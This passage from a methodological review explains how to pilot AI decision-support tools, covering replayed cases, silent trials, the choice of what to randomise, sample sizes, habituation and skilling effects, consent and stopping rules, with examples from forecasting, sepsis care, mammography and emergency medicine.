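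*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (Karstens, Correia and colleagues, 2018) describes four yearly rounds of tests with 30 forecasters. On each of the first four days of a test week, the forecasters worked on one live storm and one archived storm in "displaced real time", meaning that the archived data arrived at its original pace. The pace matters because an accurate warning tool can still deliver its information too late. In 2011 and 2012 tests, forecasters at the testbed found some new storm analyses less useful when they arrived even four to six minutes late, since newer radar scans were already available. A replay that forecasters could pause could have hidden the effect of these delays.

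The testbed also recreates some of the pressure of a working office. From 2015, emergency managers received the experimental forecasts and made simulated decisions, such as whether to sound sirens. Broadcasters joined in 2016, and both groups could message the forecasters.

An archived storm lets every team face the same case, so researchers can compare their decisions directly. Nobody knows how a live storm will end, so memory and hindsight can't help the forecasters, but each group gets a different storm.

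In the 2016 round, forecasters could choose among four levels of automation when they marked a threatened area on a map and estimated the probability of danger. They could do everything by hand, start from the computer's version and change any part of it, leave only the area's shape and movement to the computer, or let the computer do everything while they watched. *Forecasters' Cognitive Task Analysis and Mental Workload Analysis* (James, Ling and colleagues, 2020) covers the nine forecasters who took part, each of whom worked on three archived and four live storms. On average, they rated their mental workload at 46.6 out of 100. In the archived storms, they took about 163 seconds to issue or update a severe thunderstorm forecast, 189 seconds for lightning and 303 seconds for tornadoes.

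These results don't show that automation saves time. Tornado forecasts were the only ones without automated guidance, but they also covered much smaller areas, which may have needed more careful drawing. The forecasters had also chosen the level of automation themselves, and the developers improved the tool after each week. To measure the effect of automation, the researchers would have had to assign its level at random for each storm.

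Another experiment there did compare displays. *The Experimental Warning Program 2022–2023 Experiment Summary* (Berry, Lyza and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a map layer that marks specific places known to be vulnerable to severe weather. Each week, three teams of two forecasters worked through eight recorded storms. For each storm a team had the map layer, experimental graphics about timing, or both, and the teams rotated through these conditions. The designers expected the layer to have little effect on whether or when forecasters issued a warning, but to change what they told local officials.

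The early results cover nine teams from the first three weeks. In one overnight storm in Alabama, all the teams issued their tornado warnings within about five minutes of each other, whichever display they had. In another case, a tornado formed suddenly in an area where the standard map showed few places. Every team issued a warning, but only teams that had the layer tagged the storm as particularly dangerous.

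This is the direction the designers intended, though the evidence is thin. With one team per condition each week, only three teams would have worked that storm without the layer, and the researchers chose the storm as an especially telling example. Berry and colleagues also do not report whether the tag was justified, and a display that led forecasters to tag every tornado would have done just as well on this measure.

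### Intensive-care records with different displays

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) replayed the records of real patients who had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Twenty-five doctors in specialist training for intensive care each planned treatment for the same four patients, with an AI display for three of them and without one for the fourth. The researchers had trained their model on half of the records of more than 30,000 patients and chosen the four cases from the other half.

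The seven displays ranged from a plain treatment recommendation to predicted risks and summaries of what other doctors had done for similar patients. The researchers used each display for only two patients, which gave them five or six decisions for each pairing of display and patient. Using every display for every patient would have left very few decisions per pairing.

The doctors imagined they were preparing for a morning round. They could look at the AI output at any point or ignore it, and they described their plan in their own words while thinking aloud. This is close to the realistic task that *Over-Relying on Reliance* had called for.

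One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because his body was holding too much fluid. All the displays for him mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered them. This difference could still be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.07). The researchers also had not predicted the pattern, but found it when they studied the transcripts afterwards.

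It is unclear whether diuretics were the right choice. The man's original doctors did not give them at that point, but they may have been wrong. The replay can suggest that mentioning an option makes doctors consider it, but it cannot show whether their patients would do better.

All six doctors who saw the plain recommendation for the same man agreed with its advice to stop one of his blood pressure drugs. But most doctors in the other groups judged his condition in a way that led to the same plan, so we can learn little about the recommendation's effect from its 100% take rate.

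Another display showed that a woman in her sixties had a history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked further into her record, decided that the problem had resolved and concluded that she could take more fluid. None of the six doctors without a display gave her more than a litre. The display had prompted a closer look, after which the doctors did the opposite of what the AI would have suggested, and a count of agreement would have missed this effect. Thinking aloud may have encouraged some of this care, since people who have to explain a decision may examine the record more closely than they would on a busy ward.

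### How closely a replay matches real work

Breast screening lets researchers compare replayed decisions with real ones directly, because clinics keep both the images and the radiologists' original decisions. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. Their performance was significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and varied less between radiologists. If doctors make more mistakes in a replay than at work, a decision aid has more mistakes to correct and may look more useful than it is.

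Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. They had ten readers in Australia reread sets of about 200 examinations from their own work in the past five years. Agreement between the old and new decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 when readers worked in their usual clinic and 0.73 in a laboratory that imitated it. When other readers read one set twice under identical conditions, agreement between their two readings was 0.77, so much of the disagreement was ordinary inconsistency. Overall accuracy tended to be higher in the test than in the original readings, possibly because readers found more of the cancers.

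Soh and colleagues' choice of cases may explain part of this improvement. Each set was meant to include ten cancers the reader had found and ten they had missed, although some readers had not missed that many. The readers' original score on these cancers was therefore about 50% by design. Someone who normally finds 80% of cancers would probably do better on a second reading in any setting.

Soh and colleagues suggest that radiologists in earlier studies performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory partly because the clinic gave them extra images or computer assistance. In their own study, agreement was lowest, at 0.69, among a separate group of five readers who worked without the patients' previous mammograms. A replay should therefore include everything people would normally consult, even if it seems unrelated to the tool.

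Another worry is that doctors may remember the cases. The readers who went through the same set twice did no better the second time, which suggests memory matters little for people who read thousands of similar images a year. But a family doctor is more likely to remember a patient. The clinic could use records from another practice, but its doctors would lack the personal knowledge they bring to real visits.

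Most replays also contain a much higher share of rare cases than everyday work does. About 10% of the examinations in Soh and colleagues' sets showed cancer, compared with about 0.7% of women at screening. Researchers can reweight the results to restore the natural mix, as in the clinic's calculation, but reweighting does not undo any change in how people behave when they see more of these cases. Doctors who have seen several patients with diabetes in an hour may become quicker to suspect it in the next patient.

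A pilot needs to compare two designs, and neither mammography study did. If a replay makes doctors a little more careful with both designs, the comparison may still be sound, but it will be misleading if the artificial setting helps one design more than the other. A replay will probably make the icon look better than it is, because a doctor with no patient waiting and no telephone ringing has time to notice it. The pop-up benefits less because it appears in front of the doctor anyway.

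Decisions can also be distorted because they have no consequences. A participant can order a test without having to explain it to a patient or deal with the result. The clinic can check for this by comparing participants' decisions on visits shown without an alert with what the original doctors did. If participants test 30 in 100 flagged patients when they see no alert, while doctors at the clinic normally test 10, the replay itself has changed their behaviour, apart from any effect of the designs.

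### What silent running can reveal

In silent running, the model makes predictions on live cases before the outcome occurs, so nobody has to reconstruct the record or hide the outcome. Researchers also call this a silent evaluation, a shadow trial or a shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). The scoping review led by Adelaide University found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. According to the university, some used performance measures that had no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

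A silent trial can reveal faults that tests on stored data miss. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. On stored images its AUC was 0.90. When a research team ran it on new patients between August and December 2020, without telling the doctors the results, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model marked every kidney as obstructed.

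The new patients were younger, and the obstruction was more often on the right side, but adjusting the model for these differences barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.84 without new training data. After retraining, the model reached 0.92 in a second silent trial. If the team had gone straight to a live pilot, doctors might have ignored the tool for good reason, and a better display would not have helped.

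Silent running also shows how many alerts a design would produce. At the threshold the team used, the final model would have produced alerts for about 380 of the 711 kidney scans in the second silent trial, and only about 75 of those alerts would have been correct. About four in five would have been false, which an AUC of 0.92 does not show. The designers could raise the threshold or show the probability without an alert.

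The output also has to arrive before the decision. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for silent trials in pathology, which has been installed at three institutions. There it runs a model that predicts from an ordinary microscope slide whether a tumour has an EGFR gene mutation. At regular intervals, the software searches the laboratory's records for eligible cases, sends each new slide to the model, collects the result and logs every step. It skips slides it has already sent, so repeated searches do not count them twice.

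Researchers can use the logs to calculate the share of eligible cases that the system found, how often it failed and how long each result took. A model that is accurate on every slide it receives may still be of little use if many slides never reach it, or if the result comes after the doctor has chosen a treatment. Campanella and colleagues stress that the software does not establish whether a model is safe or improves care. Their paper shows that the software can run in different hospitals, but gives no figures for accuracy, failures or delays.

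### What silent running leaves open

The homelessness project shows both the value and the limits of silent running. Allegheny County normally gives rental assistance to tenants in the order they apply. Vajiac and colleagues' model instead covered everyone facing eviction, including people who had not applied. On 1 September 2022 it listed the 100 tenants most likely to use homelessness services within a year, while the county continued with its usual process.

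Over the following year, 22 of the 100 used those services, close to the 20% that the researchers had expected from past data. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%, compared with about 2% of all tenants facing eviction who become homeless within a year. Only 12 people on the list received rental assistance. Another 17 became homeless without applying for or receiving help.

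The silent trial shows only that the model's list included these 17 people, although Vajiac and colleagues write that the model would have led to assistance for them. The model did not account for eligibility rules, so some might not have qualified. Staff might have doubted the list or failed to reach the tenants, and the money might have come too late to keep them housed. The assistance may also have prevented homelessness among some of the 12 who received it, in which case the count of 22 understates the original risk. The researchers were planning a randomised trial to test whether assistance helps the people the model selects.

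Joshi and colleagues suggest using silent trials to measure a short-term outcome closely related to the one that matters, which can show how the model behaves in new conditions without waiting years. The results still describe only the model and usual care, not the effect of a display. Accuracy may also change once the tool goes live, because doctors who act on its output change the data it later receives.

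### Using silent logs to plan a live pilot

A silent log is most useful for a later pilot if it also records what people decided. For each eligible patient, the clinic would store the model's output, when it was ready, whether and when the doctor ordered a test, and any later diagnosis. From these records, the clinic can calculate how often doctors test flagged patients without an alert, which is 10 in 100. An alert can therefore add at most 90 tests per 100 such patients.

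An error in this figure can make a pilot's planned size badly wrong. If doctors already test 25 in 100 flagged patients and the pop-up raises this to 35, the pilot needs about 330 flagged patients in each group instead of 40. The kidney transplant trial by Osmanodja and colleagues had this problem with its control group. A few months of silent running would have shown how often patients already had the discussion that the trial measured, but only if the team had also asked patients about it.

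The log can show how often the same patient would trigger an alert, which would have been useful for the heart failure pop-up that Blecker and colleagues tested. There may be fewer alerts in live use if the alert stops once a doctor acts on it. The clinic can also simulate several rules on the same log, such as one alert per visit or one per month, and discard those that would interrupt doctors too often.

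The system should keep running silently for the comparison group after the live pilot begins, so that the same rule defines eligible cases in both groups. If it stops, the clinic won't know which patients in that group the model would have flagged. Comparing flagged patients in the pop-up group with all patients in the comparison group would make the pop-up look more effective than it is, since flagged patients are more likely to need a test anyway. Comparing the pop-up group only with the earlier silent period would be weaker, because staff, patients or testing guidelines may have changed since then.

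## Live pilots and what to randomise

In a live pilot, the clinic switches on the pop-up for some real decisions and leaves it off for others. It could randomise by patient, doctor, practice or week. These choices estimate different effects, and one can require about six times as many patients as another.

### Randomising cases

If the clinic randomises patients, every doctor sees the pop-up for some flagged patients and not for others. This is easy to automate because the record system can store each patient's assignment or derive it from the patient's number, as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. Randomising patients is also statistically efficient, because a doctor who tests nearly everyone does so in both groups.

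Randomising by patient measures the pop-up's effect on one patient when the doctor also sees it for about half of the others. The clinic would rather know the effect when the pop-up appears for all of them, and contamination can make the two differ. Doctors may learn from the pop-up which patients to test and then test similar patients in the comparison group, which makes the pop-up look less effective than it is. Or they may start to take the absence of a pop-up as a sign that all is well and test fewer patients in the comparison group, which makes the pop-up look more effective than it is.

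Hospitals can run such tests quickly. The *Rapid Randomized Controlled Trial Lab* at NYU Langone, a hospital network in New York, has completed 47 trials with 16 departments. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes one that tested an alert prompting nurses to order flu vaccines for hospital patients. Nurses accepted only 2% of the alerts, and interviews showed that many wrongly thought a doctor had to countersign the order. The new version stated that no signature was needed. For five weeks, the record system randomly assigned about 2,000 patients to each version. An alert kept returning until someone ordered the vaccine or the patient stopped being eligible, so better wording should have reduced the number of alerts. The old version appeared 23.6 times per patient per day and the new one 23.1 times, a difference that could easily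 be due to chance.

Austrian and colleagues note that nurses probably saw both versions, sometimes on the same day, which may have reduced the measured effect. This is a serious problem when people need to read a message only once. A nurse who learned from the new alert that no signature was necessary would know it for every patient, including those with the old alert. The test therefore cannot show whether the new wording taught nurses nothing or taught them something they applied to all their patients.

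### Randomising decision-makers

If the clinic randomises doctors, each doctor sees the pop-up for all flagged patients or for none. This estimates the effect of giving a doctor the tool, which is closer to what happens after a full release. Contamination can still occur if doctors discuss the pop-up with colleagues or share patients. Doctors may also compete for resources, so if those with the pop-up fill the laboratory with blood tests, the others may order fewer.

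This design needs many more cases. Suppose doctors adopt the suggestion for 15% of flagged patients with the current wording, and the clinic wants to know whether a new wording raises this take rate to 25%. If all decisions were independent, the number of cases in each arm would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

Here p₁ is 0.15 and p₂ is 0.25, while 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. The formula gives about 247 cases per arm.

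But decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike, and the intra-person correlation, ρ, measures how alike. It is 0 if two decisions by one doctor are no more similar than decisions by different doctors, and 1 if each doctor always decides the same way. With m cases per doctor, the clinic must multiply the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each arm needs about 716 cases, or 36 doctors.

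Running the pilot for longer reduces the number of doctors needed, but only up to a point. With 100 cases per doctor, each arm still needs 27 doctors, and it needs at least 25 no matter how many cases each doctor sees. A clinic with only ten doctors per arm could not reliably detect this 10-point rise, however long it ran the pilot. The smallest rise it could reliably detect is about 16 points.

The same correlation helps if the clinic randomises patients, because each doctor's habits affect both arms equally. The clinic would then need about 222 cases per arm, from 23 doctors in total, if the new wording has a similar effect on every doctor. Among the published trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, those that randomised decision-makers had a median of about 100 decision-makers, and those that randomised decisions had a median of about 28.

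*Building Electronic Tools To Enhance and Reinforce Cardiovascular Recommendations for Heart Failure* (Mukhopadhyay, 2025) describes a trial at NYU Langone that randomised heart specialists to compare two ways of recommending the same type of drug, which many eligible patients do not receive. One group saw an alert at the top of the patient's chart during the visit. Another received messages between visits that listed several eligible patients, and a third received neither. The team calculated that it needed 1,503 patients to detect a 10-point difference between any two groups. This is about 500 per group, twice the 247 in the clinic's simplest calculation, partly because the team had to correct for making three comparisons.

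The trial included 2,211 patients. Doctors prescribed the drug to 29.6% of patients in the alert group, 15.6% in the message group and 11.7% in the group with neither. The analysis counted every patient in their doctor's group, whether or not the doctor used the tool, and allowed for differences between doctors. The system also recorded eligibility in the group with neither tool by running a silent alert, according to the review *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration* (2026).

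Smaller trials of this kind give less certain results. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease*, a review, includes a trial of a similar alert at the Yale New Haven Health System with 93 clinicians and 1,310 patients. Clinicians added a recommended type of drug for 25.7% of patients with the alert and 18.7% without it. The 95% interval for the relative increase ran from 3% to 93%, so the alert may have made almost no difference or nearly doubled the rate.

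### Randomising sites

If the clinic belongs to a network, the network could give each practice one version of the pop-up. Colleagues would then see the same screen and could discuss it freely. Comparing practices would estimate the effect of giving a whole practice one version, including anything doctors learn from one another.

Randomising whole practices requires an even larger sample, because doctors in the same practice often have similar patients and habits. The table shows the sample needed to detect the rise from 15% to 25% with 20 cases per doctor. It assumes five doctors per practice and a correlation of 0.03 between cases of different doctors in the same practice.

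| Unit randomised | Cases per arm | Doctors in the whole pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 222 | 23 |
| Doctors | 716 | 72 |
| Practices | 1,310 | 140 |

Austrian and colleagues randomised outpatient practices in a test of three versions of an alert about patients who smoke. One version showed doctors how much they could earn by counselling the patient, another stressed good care, and the third stressed the institution's expectations. In the first round, the alert appeared about 27,000 times, and doctors acted on 27% of the alerts about earnings, 21% of those about good care and 25% of those about the institution's expectations.

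If every alert were independent, the gap between acceptance rates of 21% and 25% would be more than seven standard errors. The team used a model that allowed for differences between practices and included data from other rounds. The estimated odds of acceptance with the good-care message were 0.90 times those with the institutional message, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.63. If doctors accept 25% of alerts with the institutional message, this interval corresponds to accepting about 14% to 35% with the good-care message.

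Two more rounds, which added images to the alert, found no significant differences either. Austrian and colleagues suggest that changes to the display may be too weak to alter clinical habits. They may be right, but the intervals are so wide that the test could have missed a large effect of the wording.

The test also had practical problems. The three groups differed before it began, with acceptance rates of 26%, 21% and 21%, and the network reorganised some practices while it was running. The data came from departments in the record system, which did not always match the practices the team had randomised. Austrian and colleagues now compare the groups' starting rates before they randomise, and they recommend randomising the same units that appear in the data.

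### Randomising time periods

The clinic could also turn the pop-up on and off for everyone in randomly chosen weeks. This design is simple, colleagues always have the same screen, and each doctor contributes to both arms. It estimates the effect of the pop-up in a week when it is on, among doctors who have recently worked without it. Doctors may remember in an "off" week what they learned in an "on" week, which would contaminate the comparison. The clinic also needs many weeks, because a holiday or a flu outbreak affects all the decisions in a week.

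The weakest version of this design compares one period before a single change with one period after it. Austrian and colleagues used it for the later versions of the flu alert. They had found that nurses often dismissed the alert without realising that it would return. The third version had no dismiss button, so a nurse had to order the vaccine or give a reason for not doing so. Alerts fell from 23.0 to 8.4 per patient per day. A fourth version, which did not fire in unsuitable units such as the recovery area after surgery, reduced them further, to 7.3.

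The fall in alerts was so large and direct that the redesign very probably caused it. The effect on vaccination is less clear. The share of patients who met the vaccination standard when they left hospital was 90.8% in the randomised round (February to April), 87.7% with the third version (September to December) and 89.0% with the fourth (January and February). Either the redesign or the time of year could explain the small drop.

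Pilots that run for several weeks can also show how use of a tool changes over time. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial published in *Nature Medicine*. The trial followed 1,138 patients in two emergency units, one of which had SHAKED, a system that uses several language models to suggest diagnoses and treatments. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs to be appropriate. But the share of decisions for which doctors used the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds of use fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. For a doctor with an even chance of using the system at the start of a shift, this would mean a 21% chance after four hours and 7% after eight.

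Yesil attributes the fall in use during shifts to tiredness. Doctors late in a shift may also have had more patients waiting, or simpler decisions left to make. Use did vary with the type of decision, and the odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations. The fall over the four weeks may have a different cause, such as the novelty wearing off. A one-day pilot would have missed that longer-term fall, and a pilot that covered only the first hours of each shift would have overestimated overall use.

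The system was not associated with shorter stays, which averaged 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes faster with it, but this could be due to chance. The trial had only one unit on each side, so other differences between the units could also explain the results. Even so, the comparison is more informative than the figures in Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), where the developers of Shaked, at the Rambam hospital in Haifa, credit it with cutting admission times by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes.

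Busy doctors sometimes act on decision support. In the heart failure trial, the busiest third of specialists prescribed the drug to 31.2% of patients with the alert and 5.5% without it. Among the rest, the rates were 28.2% and 14.8%. Design may explain why this result differs from the one in the emergency unit. The heart failure alert appeared in the chart automatically, while doctors in the emergency unit had to open the software.

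### Four effects of repeated exposure

Most randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decisions do not examine how a tool's effect changes as people use it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 such trials, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Researchers randomised decision-makers in 189 of them, single decisions in 52 and groups of decision-makers in 11. Only 51 trials, or 19%, assessed whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after people lost the tool. The review relied on an AI tool for screening, and one person checked the extracted data, so the counts may be slightly off.

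Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that would fill this gap. Let Y(past, now) be the average outcome of a decision at a given point in the pilot. "Past" is 1 if the decision-maker had the tool for every earlier case and 0 if for none. "Now" is 1 if the tool is on for the present case and 0 if it is off. The example column uses invented figures for the clinic. By week 12, doctors who have never had the pop-up make 60 correct decisions per 100 flagged patients. Those who see it for the first time make 75, those who have always had it make 68, and those who have just lost it make 55.

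| Effect | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global (τ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 68 − 60 = +8 |
| Immediate (δ) | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 75 − 60 = +15 |
| Habituation (Δ) | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 68 − 75 = −7 |
| Skilling (λ) | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 55 − 60 = −5 |

The global effect is what the clinic gains from using the pop-up throughout, and it always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A negative skilling effect means doctors make worse decisions without the tool than they would have if they had never used it. This matters if the software might fail or the clinic might withdraw it.

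A pilot that measured only the global effect would report a gain of 8 and miss the fact that nearly half of the initial benefit had gone. The signs of the effects also suggest what to change:

| Immediate | Habituation | Global | Meaning | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Helps at once, and more with use | Keep the design; a short pilot understates the benefit |
| + | − | + | Helps, but the benefit shrinks | Retrain users, or show advice on fewer cases |
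| + | − | − | Helps at first, then does harm | The same, before any release |
| − | + | + | Harms at first, then helps | Train users before live work, or simplify the screen |
| − | + | − | Harms less with use, but still harms | Simplify the screen and test again |
| − | − | − | Harms at once, and more with use | Withdraw the design |

Wang and Baiocchi suggest the remedies for the rows where the immediate and habituation effects have opposite signs. They add that the signs do not explain why people behave as they do. A shrinking benefit may mean that doctors have begun to follow the advice blindly or to ignore it, and these problems need opposite solutions. They recommend interviews to find out which it is. The clinic could also check its logs, since doctors will agree with wrong advice more often if they are following it blindly, and with right advice less often if they are ignoring it.

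A change in the global effect over time does not prove that people have got used to the tool. If τ₁ is the effect at the start, when nobody has any experience, then

τₜ − τ₁ = (δₜ − δ₁) + Δₜ.

The first part is a change in how the tool affects newcomers, which might happen because sicker patients arrive in winter or the laboratory runs short of tests. Only Δₜ comes from repeated exposure. The fall in use of the emergency system can't be separated into these two parts, because the published summary gives no figures for doctors who first encountered the system in the fourth week.

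### The stepped double wedge

To estimate all four effects, a pilot needs people with different histories at the same point in time. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, groups start using a tool at different times, and all of them keep it. Wang and Baiocchi add groups that lose the tool at different times, as well as one that always has it and one that never does. They call this a stepped double wedge. For a four-week pilot of the pop-up, it would look like this:

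| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | On | On | On | On |
| Never | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Start in week 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| Start in week 3 | Off | Off | On | On |
| Start in week 4 | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Stop in week 2 | On | Off | Off | Off |
| Stop in week 3 | On | On | Off | Off |
| Stop in week 4 | On | On | On | Off |

In week 3, the doctors who start that week show the response to first getting the pop-up. The "never" group and those who start in week 4 have not had it, while the "always" group and those who stop in week 4 have had it all along. The doctors who stop in week 3 have just lost it. Because all the groups are working in the same week, the season is the same and their patients differ only by chance.

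The design leaves few doctors in each group. Wang and Baiocchi derive the allocation that minimises the worst-case error across the four effects. For 100 doctors and four weeks, their formulas put about 18 in the "never" group, 15 in the "always" group and between 8 and 15 in each of the others. By the last week, only 33 of the 100 contribute to the estimate of the global effect. If the clinic gave half the doctors the pop-up throughout, all 100 would contribute. The record system also has to follow a separate schedule for each doctor. Austrian and colleagues found that their record system did not easily support randomising clinicians at all.

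The method assumes that doctors do not influence one another, that the tool affects outcomes only through the doctor's decision, that the model stays the same, and that the advice is a single recommended decision. A system that produces text, such as SHAKED, would need a different definition of agreement. If its language models changed during the pilot, the effect of the change would be mixed up with the effect of experience.

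### The bias from randomising cases

When the clinic randomises patients, no doctor has the history needed to measure the global effect. Each doctor has seen the pop-up for only about half of their earlier flagged patients, so any change that comes with exposure is incomplete. Wang and Baiocchi calculate the resulting error for three simple models of behaviour.

In the first model, automation bias grows, and people become more likely to agree with advice, right or wrong, as they see more of it. In the second, they develop alert fatigue and agree less as they see more wrong advice. In the third, they become calibrated, agreeing more with right advice and less with wrong advice. Here p is the share of cases in which the tool is on, μ is the share of advice that is right, and β is the strength of the change. The table shows the long-run error when the outcome is the share of correct decisions.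 The last column uses p = 0.5, μ = 0.8 and β = 0.2, or −0.2 for alert fatigue.

| Behaviour | Error in the estimated effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β | 6 points too low |
| Alert fatigue | −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)(1 − μ)β | 1.2 points too high |
| Calibration | −(1 − p)β | 10 points too low |

In this model, people agree with right and wrong advice equally often, so more agreement means more correct decisions whenever the advice is usually right. A pilot run while automation bias is growing would therefore underestimate the benefit. Real doctors often have information that the AI lacks, and their blind agreement could do harm that the formula leaves out.

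Every error in the table shrinks as p approaches 1. If the pop-up appeared for 80% of flagged patients instead of 50%, the errors would fall by 60%. But the smaller comparison group would make the estimate less precise, so the clinic would need roughly 56% more cases to compensate.

A biased design can still give the better estimate if it is much more precise. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of automation bias, the double wedge estimated the global effect more accurately than randomised decisions only when there were more than about 175 decision-makers (β = 0.2) or about 830 (β = 0.1). For alert fatigue, it needed more than 5,800 even when the effect was strong. Few pilots are that large. A clinic with 70 doctors would probably do better to give half of them the pop-up throughout and track the difference each week. This would show whether the benefit fades, although the clinic could not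 be sure that habituation was the cause.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that researchers' other choices can also change how people respond to advice. They model three ways this might happen. In one, the treatment exposure model, people follow advice only if they see it often enough to make it part of their routine. Suppose a judge follows the scores only when they accompany more than 60% of cases. A pilot that shows scores in half of the cases would then find no effect, even though a full release would have a large one.

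The other two models imply the opposite, that a pilot would overstate how people respond after full release. Under a capacity constraint, people can act on only so many warnings. If a doctor has time to follow up five patients a week and the model flags ten, a pilot that shows half of the pop-ups would find a take rate of 100%, which would fall to 50% after release. In the low trust model, people respond less as they see more mistakes, and a full release exposes them to more mistakes. Lowering the alert threshold to collect cases faster would also produce more warnings and more false alarms, so people in the pilot might tire of them and respond less than they would to the finished tool.

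These models build on earlier research in psychology and economics, and Raji and Liu do not establish which applies to a given group of professionals. They use the Dane County court experiment as an example because its single judge saw the risk score in only some cases. Wang and Baiocchi note that Imai and colleagues' check for carry-over in that experiment may have lacked the statistical power to detect it.

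Economists often deal with this problem by randomising in two stages, but Raji and Liu note that studies of algorithmic advice have rarely done so. The clinic could randomly assign doctors to see the pop-up for none, half or all of their flagged patients, and then randomly choose which patients trigger it in the half group. If doctors in that group respond to a pop-up as often as doctors who see it for every flagged patient, the number of pop-ups a doctor sees probably matters little, and later pilots can randomise by patient at a much lower cost.

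### Consent and ethical review

A live pilot changes the care of patients who may not know about it. In the United States, hospitals often class small tests of alerts and reminders as quality improvement, which does not need the full ethical review that research does. After Austrian and colleagues explained their methods to NYU Langone's ethics board, they could usually certify projects as quality improvement themselves. In *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which tested reminders about health screening, the hospital's quality committee approved the classification, and the researchers did not seek patients' consent.

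NYU Langone argues that tests of hospital procedures do not deprive patients of anything effective. This is convincing when a pilot compares two wordings of an existing alert and nobody knows which is better. Austrian and colleagues followed the same principle when they decided not to randomise the third flu alert, because they were so confident in it that they did not want to keep the old one for half of the patients. The argument is weaker for a new AI tool, since its advice may be wrong and doctors may follow it. Self-certification also lets a tool's makers judge their own project. *Learning health system strategies in the AI era* (2025) describes a faster form of review at the University of California San Diego, which avoids part of this problem because the group that assesses projects includes members of the ethics board.

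Doctors and nurses are also subjects of the experiment, because the researchers are studying their decisions. *Exposure to and experiences with a computerized decision support intervention* (2015) describes a Dutch trial of heart failure alerts in which general practice staff did not know they were taking part. Not telling staff prevents them from behaving differently because they are being watched, but it denies them any say. The clinic could instead tell all its doctors that it regularly tests versions of its alerts, without announcing which decisions it will count. It should also promise not to use the results to assess individual doctors, who might otherwise accept advice just to protect their record.

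### Safety monitoring and stopping rules

Austrian and colleagues chose safety measures before each version went live and could follow the results almost in real time. For the pop-up, the clinic might track how long visits take, how often doctors test unflagged patients, and whether the pop-up delays urgent orders. It should check cases of wrong advice separately, since a doctor who follows that advice may cause harm that doesn't show up in the averages. Someone outside the design team should see these figures and have the authority to switch the tool off.

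A small pilot can rule out only fairly common harms. When researchers see no events in n patients, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. The emergency trial recorded no adverse events among its 1,138 patients. Even if all of them had been in the unit with the system, the rate of serious harm could have been as high as about one in 380. Only one of the two units had the system, so the real limit is higher.

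The clinic should also decide in advance when it will stop the pilot. If it checks the take rate five times and stops as soon as the difference reaches the 5% significance level, it will find a difference about 14% of the time when none exists. Requiring p < 0.016 at each of the five checks reduces this to 5%. Public registration makes it harder to change such plans later. The Center for Healthcare Innovation and Delivery Science (2020), the NYU group behind the rapid trials, noted that registering the trials forced it to choose outcomes in advance.

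If the pop-up may have caused even one serious injury, the clinic should pause the pilot and review the case without waiting for statistical significance, even though one injury proves nothing about the average effect. The clinic can also set a rule for stopping if the design simply doesn't help. For example, it might stop if doctors accept ten or fewer of the first 200 pop-ups. If the true take rate were 15%, and ten doctors each received 20 pop-ups, with the correlation assumed earlier, this rule would stop the pilot by mistake about 1% of the time.

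## Which design features have changed decisions

A pilot can compare only a few designs, so the people planning it need some idea of which changes are worth testing. Without changing the model, they can choose when the advice appears, whether it is a number or an instruction, how easily people can miss or refuse it, and what other figures appear beside it. Field studies cover most of these choices, but few varied one feature at a time. Several are more than ten years old and concern points checklists or price forecasts, so they are evidence about how people respond to a display, not about what current AI can do.

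### Timing: before or after a first judgement

People tend to start from whichever comes first, the advice or their own view, and adjust too little from it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Showing advice before people have formed a view therefore risks more over-reliance, and showing it afterwards risks more under-reliance.

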